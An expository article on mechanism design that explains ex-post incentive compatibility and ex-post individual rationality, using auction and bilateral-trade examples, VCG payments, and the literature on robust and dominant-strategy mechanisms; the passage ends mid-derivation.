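# Ex-post incentive compatibility and ex-post individual rationality in mechanisms with payments, for one decision and period by period

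## Types, payments and the three moments of evaluation

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules for a collective decision when the people affected have private information about what each option is worth to them. For example, a government considering a bridge does not know how much it would be worth to the towns on either bank. A mechanism collects reports from the participants, called agents, and uses them to choose a decision and set what each agent pays or receives. Ex-post incentive compatibility requires that reporting truthfully be best for each agent whatever the others' private information turns out to be, provided that the others report truthfully. Ex-post individual rationality requires that, under the same conditions, no truthful agent would have done better by staying out.

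A seller offers one object to two bidders, Ada and Ben, in a sealed-bid sale. The object is worth 10 to Ada and 8 to Ben. Each bidder knows only his or her own value, and the seller knows neither. Each bidder writes down a number and hands it over in a sealed envelope.

The *outcome*, written a, is who gets the object: Ada, Ben or nobody. Agent i's *type*, written θ_i, is her private information; Ada's type is 10. The types of everyone except agent i are θ_-i, and the full list of types is θ. A *report* is the type an agent claims to have, which may be false. The *payment* p_i is what agent i pays, and a negative p_i is money she receives. In a *direct mechanism*, each agent's only move is to report a type, and a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome and payments. The mechanism has a *truthful equilibrium* if no agent can gain by lying when the others tell the truth.

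Not every payment rule produces such an equilibrium. If the seller gives the object for free to whoever reports the higher value, both bidders report the largest number allowed. If the winner pays her own bid, Ada gains nothing by reporting 10, because she would pay what the object is worth to her. To gain anything she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects of Ben. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey solved the case in which every bidder believes each rival's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range starting at zero. With N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of her value in equilibrium, so with two bidders Ada bids 5 and Ben bids 4. The object goes to the bidder who values it more, but neither bid equals the bidder's true value, and different beliefs would have led to different bids.

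### What quasi-linear utility assumes

How far payments can mend this depends on what money means to the agents. The usual assumption is quasi-linear utility:

u_i = v_i(a, θ) − p_i

Here v_i(a, θ) is the value of outcome a to agent i, measured in money, and her payoff is that value minus her payment. Most of *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017), a survey of many-period mechanisms, uses the same form of payoff.

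The quasi-linear formula makes strong assumptions. A unit of money is worth the same to an agent whether she has won or lost and however much she has already spent. She is risk-neutral, so she is indifferent between 5 for certain and an even chance of 10 or nothing. She also has no budget limit, so she can pay 10 for an object that is worth 10 to her. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, call quasi-linearity a "very restrictive assumption" and suspect that it often fails in practice. Some branches of economics drop it. Bergemann and Välimäki point to models of taxation over time, where agents dislike risk, and to models of managers' pay, where the owners cannot demand arbitrarily large payments from a manager.

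An agent's attitude to risk matters only when she has to average over things she does not know, such as the other bidders' types or her own future types. Cautious and bold agents alike prefer a sure gain of 2 to no gain, so comparing sure outcomes does not require assuming risk-neutrality.

The assumption lets us measure everyone's payoffs in a common unit. A designer who wants Ada to take account of a loss of 8 to Ben can charge her 8, which lowers her payoff by as much as the loss lowers his. The charge does not change how she ranks the outcomes themselves. Payments cancel in the sum of everyone's payoffs, including the seller's, so the *efficient outcome* is the one with the largest sum of values.

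Without some such restriction on preferences, mechanism design faces a classic obstacle, a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s and that Boutilier (2014) sets out in *Bayesian Games, Mechanism Design and Auctions*. Suppose that there are more than two outcomes, each is chosen for some combination of preferences, and agents may have any preferences at all. Then the only rules under which every agent has a best action regardless of what the others do are dictatorial, meaning that one agent always gets her favourite outcome. The theorem does not apply to quasi-linear agents because they cannot have just any preferences, since none of them would rather pay more for the same thing.

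### Private and interdependent values

The formula lets v_i depend on the whole list θ, but often it depends only on i's own type, θ_i. Values are then *private*, and we can write v_i(a, θ_i). Suppose the object is a painting that Ada wants to hang at home and never sell. Learning that Ben would pay 8 may change her guess about the price, but it does not change what the painting is worth to her.

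The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) describes a different case, in which several companies bid for the right to drill for oil in an unexplored area. Each has privately hired experts to run seismic tests. The amount of oil is the same for all of them, but each set of tests gives only a rough idea of it, so a company that saw a rival's results would probably revise its own estimate. Their values are therefore *interdependent*. Suppose the field is worth the average of two companies' estimates. A company whose tests suggest 60 should value the field at 80 if the rival's tests suggest 100, and at 50 if they suggest 40. Its type is 60 in both cases, but it does not know its own value until it knows the other company's type.

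Many objects fall between the painting and the oil field. If Ada may want to resell the painting one day, its worth to her depends partly on what others would pay, so the values are no longer purely private. Vickrey's analysis assumed that values are both private and statistically independent, but private values can be correlated. A bidder who loves a painting may have reason to expect that her rival does too, while each still knows exactly how much she values it.

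### The second-price auction and its general form

For private values, Vickrey proposed changing the sealed-bid sale so that the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all bidders report truthfully, Ada wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

Ada has no reason to report anything other than 10. Every report above 8 gets her the object at the same price of 8, and every report below 8 loses her the object and the gain of 2. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. Ada's reasoning works for any bid b that Ben might make, because she then faces a take-it-or-leave-it price of b. She wants to buy when b is below 10 and to walk away when it is above 10, and a report of 10 does exactly that. She can therefore choose her best report without forming any view of Ben's value or honesty, which makes truthful reporting a *dominant strategy*.

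Vickrey thought this a practical advantage too, since each bidder could focus on working out what the article was worth to her and ignore the rest of the market. He also considered and rejected charging the third-highest bid. Under that rule, bidders would bid above their values and risk winning at a loss, and how far above they bid would again depend on how they expected the others to bid.

The price of 8 has a second reading, and it is the one that generalises. If Ada were absent, Ben would have the object and a value of 8. With her there he has nothing. Her payment equals the loss that her presence causes him. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other collective decisions in the early 1970s, and the result is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The designer takes the reports at face value and picks the outcome a* with the largest total value. Agent i then pays

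p_i = max_a Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a, θ_j) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*, θ_j)

where the θ_j are the reported types. The term with the maximum is the most that the others could have had between them without her, and the last sum is what they have at the chosen outcome. In the sale, Ada pays 8 − 0 = 8. Ben pays 10 − 10 = 0, because Ada has the object whether he turns up or not.

Truth is still a best report when the agent's utility includes the payment. Her payoff is her true value at a*, plus the others' reported values at a*, minus the maximum, which depends only on the others' reports. Her report therefore affects her payoff only through the choice of a*, and she wants a* to maximise her true value plus the others' reported values. The designer maximises this same sum if she reports truthfully. When everyone is truthful, her payoff is the total value with her present minus the total value the others would have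 without her. Economists call this difference her *marginal contribution*; Ada's is 10 − 8 = 2.

Every step of the argument assumes quasi-linear utility, and Ausubel and Milgrom show how the argument fails when a bidder has a budget limit. Two licences are for sale. Bidder A values one at $1 billion and the pair at $2 billion, but cannot bid more than $1.2 billion for anything. Bidder B wants one licence and values it at $800 million. Bidder C values one licence at either $1.1 billion or nothing, and A does not know which. Without the limit, A would report truthfully and pay $800 million in either case, which she can afford. With the limit, she can bid at most $1.2 billion for the pair. If C bids nothing, A wins both licences only if that $1.2 billion exceeds her own bid for a single licence plus B's $800 million, so her single-licence bid must be below $400 million. If C bids $1.1 billion,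 she needs a single-licence bid above $800 million to beat B to the remaining licence. No bid is best in both cases, so A's choice depends on what she believes about C's value.

In the second-price auction and the VCG mechanism, agents report their types and have reason to do so honestly. The revelation principle justifies studying only mechanisms of this kind, because for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium with the same results. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) traces the principle to several economists working independently. The designer constructs the direct mechanism by working out, from each reported type, what that agent would have done in the original mechanism and doing it for her. She could then gain by lying only if she could already have gained by acting differently in the original mechanism.

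In the pay-your-own-bid sale, for instance, the seller could announce that he will halve every reported value and treat the result as the bid. Under the beliefs that made it best to bid half one's value, Ada now reports her true value of 10 and Ben reports his of 8, and Ada wins and pays 5 as before. Whether honest reporting is best for her still depends on those beliefs, so it matters at which moment we evaluate a report.

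### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Economists distinguish three moments of evaluation by what the agents know. *Ex ante*, no agent knows even her own type, so her expected payoff is an average over everyone's types. At the *interim* moment, each agent knows only her own type and averages over the others' types, θ_-i. Her own type may be informative about theirs. In an example from Boutilier, two firms have costs that tend to be high or low together. A firm puts the chance that its rival has low costs at 0.56 before learning its own costs, and at about 0.71 after learning that its own are low. *Ex post*, all the types are known, so the agent no longer averages over them. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) classifies efficiency criteria in the same way, by the stage at which one measures people's welfare.

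A mechanism can look sound from one of these points and unsound from another. Myerson's lecture contains a case with simple numbers. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and the two are independent. Both traders report in confidence to a mediator, who applies the following rule:

- If the reports are 0 and 100, they trade at $50.
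- If the reports are 0 and 20, they trade at $20 with probability 5/6.
- If the reports are 80 and 100, they trade at $80 with probability 5/6.
- If the reports are 80 and 20, they do not trade.

A seller whose true value is $0 faces a truthful buyer. His expected profit in dollars, allowing for the mediator's lottery, is as follows.

| Seller's report | Buyer's value is 100 | Buyer's value is 20 | Average |
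|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 50 | 16.67 | 33.33 |
| 80 (false) | 66.67 | 0 | 33.33 |

At the interim moment, the seller looks at the last column. Lying gains him nothing, so truth is a best report, though only just. Ex post, he would have made $16.67 more by lying if the buyer valued the object at $100, but would have lost by lying if the buyer valued it at $20. Ex ante, he does not know that his own value is $0. A seller whose value is $80 can expect no profit from this mechanism, so the ex ante figure is halfway between $0 and $33.33, or $16.67.

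"Ex post" names the point from which one judges the agent's choice. She makes that choice earlier, at the interim moment, knowing only her own type. Boutilier remarks that ex post utility is "not realistic" as a description of what players can calculate, since they do not know one another's types. Players do not need that knowledge for ex post utility to serve as a standard for judging reports. For each possible combination of the others' types, one checks whether the agent would have wished to report something else. In the second-price auction, Ada seals her envelope without learning Ben's value, and she does not need to know it, because 10 is her best report against every value he could have. The honesty of Myerson's seller, however, depends on his thinking the two kinds of buyer equally likely and not finding out which one he faces. If he learned before reporting that the buyer's value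 was $100, he would lie.

Ex-post incentive compatibility requires that, for every agent and every type, reporting truthfully does at least as well as any other report in every column of such a table. Bergemann and Morris (2009) define it as an incentive to report truthfully, if others do, whatever the others' types. Myerson's mechanism fails this test in a single column, but it satisfies the matching condition for participation, ex-post individual rationality, because no truthful trader ends up worse off than by not participating.

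## Ex-post incentive compatibility: truthfulness whatever the others' types

Myerson's seller is honest only because he does not know which buyer he faces. To write down the condition that his mechanism fails, let a(r) be the outcome that a direct mechanism picks when the agents report r, and let p_i(r) be what agent i then pays. If the true types are θ, her payoff is

U_i(r; θ) = v_i(a(r), θ) − p_i(r)

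The reports determine the outcome and the payments, while the true types determine what the outcome is worth. The mechanism is *ex-post incentive compatible*, or EPIC, if

U_i(θ_i, θ_-i; θ) ≥ U_i(r_i, θ_-i; θ) for every agent i, every true profile θ and every report r_i

The left side is her payoff from the truth, and the right side is her payoff from any other report. On both sides the others truthfully report their types, θ_-i. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, use the same inequality for payoffs of any form. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, identifies the condition with two earlier ones, the "uniform equilibrium" of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) and the "uniform incentive compatibility" of Holmstrom and Myerson.

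Truth is a dominant strategy if it is also a best report when the others lie:

U_i(θ_i, r_-i; θ) ≥ U_i(r_i, r_-i; θ) for every i, θ and r_i, and every list of reports r_-i

*Bayesian incentive compatibility* is the condition that truth is best on average:

E[U_i(θ_i, θ_-i; θ) | θ_i] ≥ E[U_i(r_i, θ_-i; θ) | θ_i] for every i, θ_i and r_i

Here E is agent i's interim average over the others' types.

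The three conditions differ greatly in the number of inequalities to check. With two agents and ten possible types each, the Bayesian condition consists of 90 inequalities per agent, one for each true type and each false report. EPIC consists of 900 per agent, because each of the 90 must hold separately for every type of the other agent. Dominance consists of 9,000 per agent, because each must also hold for every report the other agent could make.

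Dominance implies EPIC, since truthful reports are among those the others could make. EPIC implies the Bayesian condition, because if truthful reporting does at least as well as lying for every θ_-i, it also does at least as well on average under any probability distribution over θ_-i. Neither converse holds in general.

### Private values and dominant strategies

With private values, EPIC and dominance coincide, because the others' true types drop out of an agent's payoff and only their reports remain. The EPIC inequality becomes

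U_i(θ_i, θ_-i; θ_i) ≥ U_i(r_i, θ_-i; θ_i) for every θ_-i

θ_-i enters this inequality only as the others' reports. The others can report only types they might have, so an inequality that holds for every θ_-i covers everything they could report, true or false. It is therefore the dominant-strategy inequality. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, note the same equivalence for the sale of a single object.

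The proof relies on the agents reporting at the same time. Suppose Ben sees Ada's report in the second-price auction before he bids, and plans to bid 9 if she reports 10 and 0 if she reports anything else. Ada, whose value is 10, gains 10 − 9 = 1 by reporting truthfully and the full 10 by reporting 9.5. Truth is still her best report if Ben always bids his value, whatever that value is, but it is no longer dominant because his bid can now depend on hers.

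### When the rival's signal affects the value

With interdependent values, the others' true types stay in the payoff, and EPIC can hold without dominance. Let each bidder's type be a number between 0 and 10, called her *signal* and written s_i, and let the object be worth

v_i = s_i + 0.5 s_j

to her, where s_j is the other bidder's signal. The higher report wins, and the winner pays 1.5 times the other bidder's report. This is the two-bidder case of an auction that Bergemann and Morris analyse.

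If bidder j is truthful, bidder i gains s_i + 0.5 s_j − 1.5 s_j = s_i − s_j from winning. This is positive exactly when i's signal is the higher one, which is also when a truthful report wins. A bidder with the lower signal would lose money if she overreported enough to win, and a bidder with the higher signal would give up a gain if she underreported enough to lose. This holds for every pair of signals, so the auction is EPIC. The price is what the object would be worth to the winner if her signal equaled her rival's, which is the lowest signal that could have won.

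Now let her signal be 10 and her rival's 0, and let the rival report 9. The truthful bidder wins and pays 13.5 for an object worth 10, so she loses 3.5. Any report below 9 would have avoided this loss. A rival's understatement can hurt her too. If her signal is 4 and a rival with a signal of 10 reports 5, the object is worth 9 to her and the price is 7.5, but her truthful report of 4 does not win it.

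Her best report depends on how far the rival's report is from the truth. If the rival reports r_j, she wants to win when s_i + 0.5 s_j exceeds 1.5 r_j, or equivalently when r_j < s_i + 0.5(s_j − r_j). The right side is therefore a best report. It equals her own signal plus half the amount by which the rival understates, or minus half the amount by which the rival overstates. In the first example the rival overstates by 9, so this report is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, which is low enough to lose. If the rival is truthful, the correction is zero and her true signal is a best report.

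Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern when agents choose how much of a public good to provide. A quantity x costs x²/2 and is worth (θ_i + γ Σ_{j≠i} θ_j)x to agent i, so γ measures how much the others' types matter to her. Under payments that make the efficient rule EPIC, her best report is

r_i = θ_i + γ Σ_{j≠i} (θ_j − r_j)

as long as this lies in the permitted range. When the others are truthful, the sum is zero and truth is best for any γ. When γ is zero, values are private and truth is best whatever the others report. If γ is positive and the others' errors do not cancel out, truth is no longer best. Each type here is a single number, and EPIC can be much harder to achieve when types have several dimensions.

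### Honesty on average and honesty for every belief

Bayesian incentive compatibility can hold where EPIC fails almost everywhere. Suppose that two bidders have private values, independent and uniform between 0 and 10. The higher report wins, and each bidder pays r²/20, where r is her own report, whether she wins or loses. Against a truthful rival, a report of r wins with probability r/10, so a bidder with value v expects

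vr/10 − r²/20 = v²/20 − (v − r)²/20

The last term is zero when she tells the truth and reduces her payoff otherwise, so the truth is her unique best report at the interim stage.

Ex post, a bidder who values the object at 8 and faces a rival who values it at 9 loses and still pays 3.2. Reporting 0 would have saved her that money, and reporting just over 9 would have been better still, since she would have won the object for about 4.05. Against a rival who values it at 2, she wins and gains 4.8, but reporting just over 2 would have gained her about 7.8.

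In the second-price auction, the same bidder wins with probability 0.8 and pays 4 on average when she wins, so her expected payment is again 3.2. The two sales have the same winner and the same expected payment for each value, so comparing these does not reveal the problem. If the bidder now comes to believe that her rival's value is uniform between 0 and 5, she should lower her report to 5 in the everyone-pays sale, because that report is certain to win and she pays only 1.25, whereas in the second-price auction she should still report 8.

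In the everyone-pays sale, a loser's payment depends on her report, although every losing report leads to the same outcome. Bikhchandani points out that EPIC rules this out. If two of an agent's reports lead to the same outcome given the same reports from the others, they must cost her the same. Otherwise, the type meant to make the more expensive report would make the cheaper one instead. An agent's report can therefore affect her payment only by changing the outcome.

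More generally, a direct mechanism is EPIC exactly when truth is a Bayesian equilibrium for every belief the agents might hold. EPIC implies the Bayesian property because the averaging argument above works for any weights. For the converse, suppose that truth is a best report for every belief. Pick an agent, a true profile θ and a false report, and let her be certain that the others' types are θ_-i. Her expected payoff is then her payoff at that one profile, so the Bayesian inequality becomes the EPIC inequality at θ. The same argument applies to every agent, profile and report, so the mechanism is EPIC.

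Zhang and Zhou explain the result geometrically in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026). Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, and every belief is a mixture of beliefs that are certain of one profile, so checking those certain beliefs is enough.

The result does not depend on agents being certain, which real agents rarely are. Myerson's seller gains as much by lying when the buyer values the good at 100 as he loses by lying when the buyer values it at 20. He therefore lies whenever he gives the higher value a probability above one half, even 0.51.

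### Mechanisms that also ask about beliefs

The result so far covers mechanisms in which agents report only what affects the value of the outcomes. A designer could also ask them what they believe about one another and make the payments, or even the outcome, depend on their answers. Such a mechanism has more ways to keep agents honest, so it might succeed where no EPIC mechanism exists.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, examined this possibility. They let an agent's private information include her beliefs, without assuming that the designer or the other agents know how those beliefs are formed. They then asked when a goal that the designer can reach in Bayesian equilibrium for all such beliefs can also be reached with an EPIC mechanism. It can if the designer wants one particular outcome for each profile of types, or if utility is quasi-linear, he cares only about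 the decision, and he can set payments freely. In those cases, he cannot achieve more by asking agents about their beliefs.

The equivalence can fail if several outcomes are acceptable for the same profile, because the designer can then choose among them according to what the agents believe. Bergemann and Morris (2009) recall an example with two agents and two types each in which this choice lets the designer satisfy the Bayesian conditions for all beliefs although EPIC fails. The equivalence can also fail in quasi-linear settings if the budget must balance, because what one agent pays another must receive, so the designer can't adjust each agent's payment separately.

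### Do unknown beliefs justify using only such mechanisms?

These theorems apply to a designer who insists on a given decision whatever the agents believe. A seller who wants revenue might accept different results under different beliefs. The economist Robert Wilson had criticised game theory for assuming too much common knowledge, and many mechanism designers responded by using only dominant-strategy mechanisms. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, observed that this step had little theoretical support, because a seller who does not know the bidders' beliefs might do best with a more complicated auction in which bidders also report those beliefs.

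Chung and Ely consider a seller who has an estimate of the distribution of bidders' values but no information about their beliefs, and who judges each auction by its lowest expected revenue over all possible beliefs. Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, explains the logic of their result in joint work with Yi-Chun Chen. The best dominant-strategy auction earns the same expected revenue, R, whatever the bidders believe. Suppose that under one assumption about their beliefs, no mechanism earns more than R. Then no mechanism's lowest expected revenue can exceed R. Chung and Ely show that such an assumption exists if the distribution of values satisfies a regularity condition.

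The result extends well beyond auctions, though not to every setting. Li and Chen find that it holds for trade between a known buyer and a known seller. For trade in which either party may turn out to be the buyer, however, they construct a single mechanism that earns strictly more than the best dominant-strategy mechanism under every assumption about beliefs. Roughly, the result depends on whether each type is tempted by the same lies under every decision rule and whatever the other agents report.

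An October 2025 version of Zhang and Zhou's paper derives Chung and Ely's theorem from a more general principle. Each value a bidder might have is paired with the belief that makes truthful reporting hardest to induce. If a mechanism that satisfies the incentive constraints of these types also satisfies those of all other types, asking about beliefs cannot raise the designer's guaranteed payoff. The principle also covers votes between two alternatives without payments, where a generalised form of majority rule is optimal. Yamashita and Zhu's *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (2022) extends the same debate from dominant strategies to EPIC.

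Börgers (2017), in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, replied to Chung and Ely with an argument based on side bets. To see how a bet can help the seller, suppose a third bidder, Cleo, joins the second-price auction. Ada thinks there is an 80% chance that Cleo's value is above 5, and Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that it is not. The seller lets them bet 1 on whether it is, settles the bet by Cleo's report and charges each a fee of 0.1. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so both accept. Cleo has no stake in the bet and still reports truthfully. If Ada and Ben had agreed about Cleo's value, they would not have bet, and the seller would have earned only the auction revenue.

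The auction with betting never earns less than the auction without it and sometimes earns more. Their worst-case revenue is the same, so a seller who looks only at worst cases would regard the two as equally good. Chung and Ely's theorem still holds, since it concerns guaranteed revenue, but it does not show that a seller should be content with the dominant-strategy auction.

Later work has tried to build the objection into the criterion. Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, propose keeping a mechanism unless another feasible one does at least as well in every plausible scenario and better in at least one. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), the designer has an ordered list of beliefs and uses the later ones to break ties. One version of that criterion amounts to requiring that a mechanism have the best worst case and that no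 other mechanism is sometimes better and never worse.

The case for using only EPIC mechanisms is therefore strongest when the designer needs a particular decision to be right under all beliefs. It is weaker for a seller who would take extra revenue when the bidders disagree. Such a seller has to accept that whether Ada bets depends on her beliefs, a dependence that EPIC was meant to remove.

### What an agent has to know

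An agent in an EPIC mechanism can choose her best report without knowing the others' types. In the auction with interdependent values, a bidder with a signal of 10 does not know what the object is worth to her. She can still report 10, because if her rival is honest, she wins exactly when the object is worth more to her than the price.

She does have to trust that her rival is honest, because the object's value depends on his true signal and the price depends on his report, and her reasoning works only if the two are the same. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) stress that with dominant strategies agents need not think about one another's motives or rationality. The three conditions require different things of an agent who wants to be sure that truth is her best report.

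| Condition | Does she need beliefs about the others' types? | Must she trust the others to be truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Yes | Yes |
| EPIC | No | Yes |
| Dominant strategy | No | No |

The designer can ignore the bidders' beliefs, but he has to know how signals affect values. If the rival's signal really had a weight of 0.8, the right price would be 1.8 times the rival's report. If the price were still 1.5 times the report, the winner would gain s_i − 0.7 s_j, so a bidder whose signal was slightly lower than her rival's would want to exaggerate it.

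### Other equilibria

EPIC guarantees that truth-telling is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one, which makes it harder to justify trusting the others to be honest. In the same auction, suppose Ada always reports 10 and Ben always reports 0, with ties going to Ada. She gets the object free whatever the signals are, so she cannot do better. Ben cannot outbid her, and even if ties went to him, to win he would have to pay 15, the most the object could be worth. Neither would want to change their report after learning the other's signal, so this is also an ex-post equilibrium, and it gives Ada the object even when Ben's signal is higher. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely, 2019) shows that auctions of this kind have many equilibria, many of them inefficient.

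The second-price auction with private values has a similar equilibrium, but there Ben has a dominant strategy and doesn't play it. With interdependent values he has no dominant strategy, but he can still rule out some reports. If his signal is 8, a report of 3 does at least as well as a report of 0 whatever Ada does, and sometimes better, because the object is worth at least 8 to him and he pays less than 4.5 when he wins against a report below 3.

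Repeating this kind of reasoning leads both bidders to report truthfully. A bidder's best report is her signal plus half of what her rival has understated. Reports can be at most 10 away from the truth, so a sensible bidder stays within 5 of her signal. If she expects her rival to do the same, she stays within 2.5, and each further round of reasoning halves this distance. It is enough that each bidder avoids bad reports, expects the other to avoid them, and so on without end, so neither has to assume at the start that the other is honest.

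With more bidders, the errors of several rivals can add up. Bergemann and Morris (2009) show that in the symmetric case, with I agents and a weight of γ on each rival's type, this reasoning works only if γ is below 1/(I − 1). Three bidders with a weight of 0.5 reach this limit, since two rivals who are each wrong by 10 can together shift the third bidder's best report by 10. For the auction, Bergemann and Morris change the rule slightly, so that with a small probability each bidder's chance of getting the object rises steadily with her report. A truthful report is then strictly better than any lie when rivals are truthful. Chung and Ely can keep the original rule because they also discard reports that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse, but they need a stronger condition on values when there are more than two bidders.

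If γ is too large, no mechanism can guarantee the right result from rational behaviour alone. For example, suppose two agents with types between 0 and 1 both value a project at θ_1 + θ_2. Their interests coincide, so any efficient rule is EPIC without payments. But if each agent, whatever her type θ_i, is sure the other's type is 1 − θ_i, then every type thinks the project is worth 1. Every type therefore has the same reasons for choosing a message, and the mechanism cannot separate them.

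A weaker requirement is that every ex-post equilibrium give an acceptable result, which economists call *full ex-post implementation*. *Ex post implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2008) shows that a further condition, ex post monotonicity, is necessary for this and, in standard economic settings, sufficient. The sale of a single object with interdependent values satisfies the condition, so some mechanism achieves full ex-post implementation, though the simple auction above does not. Under particular beliefs, such a mechanism may still have Bayesian equilibria with unacceptable results.

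### Agents who depart from standard rationality

In *Ex-post Behavioral Implementation*, Barlo and Dalkıran (2026) show how a mechanism can eliminate unwanted equilibria. A firm has two divisions in different countries, and each knows only whether its own market is good or bad. Headquarters wants to expand if both markets are good, contract if both are bad, and be prudent otherwise. Both divisions also like that policy best in each case. If headquarters applies this rule to their reports, truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium.

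Suppose, however, that both divisions always report a bad market, so that the firm always contracts. When both markets are in fact good, either division could move the firm to prudence by reporting truthfully. Both divisions prefer prudence to contraction, so the false reports are not an equilibrium. Barlo and Dalkıran check all sixteen combinations of reporting strategies and find that truthful reporting is the only ex-post equilibrium.

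The divisions in this example rank the policies consistently, but the theory also covers agents who do not. Such an agent might choose expansion over prudence when only those two are available, yet choose prudence when contraction is added. No utility function describes her choices, so the EPIC inequality cannot be applied to her. Barlo and Dalkıran replace it with a condition on choices. Given the others' reports, her possible reports lead to a set of outcomes. The outcome of her equilibrium report must be one she would choose from that set, whatever the others' types. When agents have ordinary preferences and the equilibrium is truthful, this condition is equivalent to EPIC.

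If an agent maximises expected utility, a report that is best against every θ_-i is also best on average, so it remains best when she knows only her own type. For other agents, ex-post equilibrium alone does not settle what they will do when they know only their own types. Barlo and Dalkıran therefore have to assume something similar, that an agent chooses a plan if, whatever the others' types, she would choose its outcome from those that the alternative plans would give. An agent who minimises her greatest possible regret can satisfy this assumption, because a report that is best against every profile gives her no regret. But Barlo and Dalkıran repeat a warning from the economist Geoffroy de Clippel that the assumption can lead to a contradiction if an agent's choices among known outcomes are inconsistent.

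## Ex-post individual rationality and its relation to truthfulness

EPIC compares one report with another, so it leaves open whether an agent would have done better by not reporting at all. That depends on her *outside option*, w_i(θ), which is what she gets by staying out when the types are θ. In the auctions so far it is zero. Let U_i(θ) be her payoff when everyone, including her, reports truthfully. A mechanism is

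- *ex ante individually rational* if E[U_i(θ)] ≥ E[w_i(θ)] for every agent i
- *interim individually rational* if E[U_i(θ) | θ_i] ≥ E[w_i(θ) | θ_i] for every i and every type θ_i
- *ex-post individually rational*, or EPIR, if U_i(θ) ≥ w_i(θ) for every i and every profile θ

Each condition implies the one above it. If U_i − w_i is never negative, its average over the others' types is nonnegative for each of agent i's types. Averaging again over her own types therefore also gives a nonnegative value. This argument requires w_i to be the same in all three conditions. If a supplier could sell elsewhere before a tender but not after it, her outside option is worse at the end, so she may do better by accepting the outcome than by walking out, even if she should not have entered.

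The converses fail. Suppose that a seller values an object at s and a buyer values it at b, where s and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The object changes hands if b > s, and the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2 whether or not they trade. Each trader does best on average by reporting truthfully, and before learning their values both expect to gain 1/12. But a seller with a value of 1 never sells and on average pays the buyer 1/12. A buyer with a value of 0 never buys and expects to lose the same amount. If the traders could refuse to take part after learning their values, sellers above about 0.59 and buyers below about 0.41 would do so. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, point out this defect in a family of mechanisms due to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, to which this rule belongs.

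### Which condition fits which right to leave

The ex ante condition is enough when people sign a binding contract before they learn their types, as two companies might do before exploring a site together. The interim condition is needed when a bidder already knows her value as she decides whether to enter. If she can still walk away after seeing the result, only EPIR ensures that she stays. In *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) let traders leave even after a mechanism's lottery has settled the allocation and the price.

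The parties to an agreement may have different rights to leave it. Compte and Jehiel observe in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that most labour contracts let employees quit, while employers generally have less freedom to replace them. In a long relationship, someone may also be free to leave after each period, so a participation condition is needed in every period. A designer may want EPIR even where nobody has a right to leave, so that no one regrets having taken part.

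### Neither condition implies the other

In the pay-your-own-bid sale, a truthful bidder gains nothing but never loses money, so the sale is EPIR. It is not EPIC, because Ada would do better by reporting 8.5 when Ben reports 8. EPIR alone can therefore be of little value, since here it protects only truthful bidders, who have good reason to lie.

The opposite case arises in a second-price auction between two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, if each bidder also pays a charge equal to her rival's report minus 5, whether she wins or loses. When the rival reports less than 5, the charge is negative and she receives money. She cannot influence the charge, so reporting her true value is still best for her whatever her rival reports. The charge is zero on average, so a bidder with value v expects v²/20, the same as without it. A bidder with a value of 3 expects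 0.45 and is willing to enter. But if her rival's value is 9, she loses the auction and pays 4.

### Charges that depend only on the others

The same step works in any mechanism. Adding a term h_i(r_-i) that depends only on the others' reports to agent i's payment lowers both sides of her EPIC inequality by h_i(θ_-i). The inequality holds exactly when it held before, but her payoff falls by that amount. A designer can therefore make an EPIC mechanism EPIR as well by finding, for each θ_-i, the type of agent i that falls furthest short of its outside option and paying her that shortfall, whatever she reports. Truthfulness thus never rules out voluntary participation if someone can fund these payments.

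For the sale of a single object, Goyal and Narayanan show that once the designer has settled who gets the object at each profile, EPIC determines every payment up to a term that depends only on the others' signals. With private values, a bidder's payoff is her lowest type's payoff plus the integral of her probability of winning from that type up to her own. Against Ben's 8, Ada's probability of winning is 0 below 8 and 1 above it, so the integral up to 10 is 2, which is her gain in the second-price auction.

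This makes the lowest type the natural one to check. Suppose that types are single numbers, that the outside option is zero, and that no outcome becomes less valuable to an agent as her own type rises. Let ℓ be her lowest type. Then

U_i(θ_i, θ_-i) ≥ v_i(a(ℓ, θ_-i), θ_i, θ_-i) − p_i(ℓ, θ_-i) ≥ v_i(a(ℓ, θ_-i), ℓ, θ_-i) − p_i(ℓ, θ_-i) = U_i(ℓ, θ_-i)

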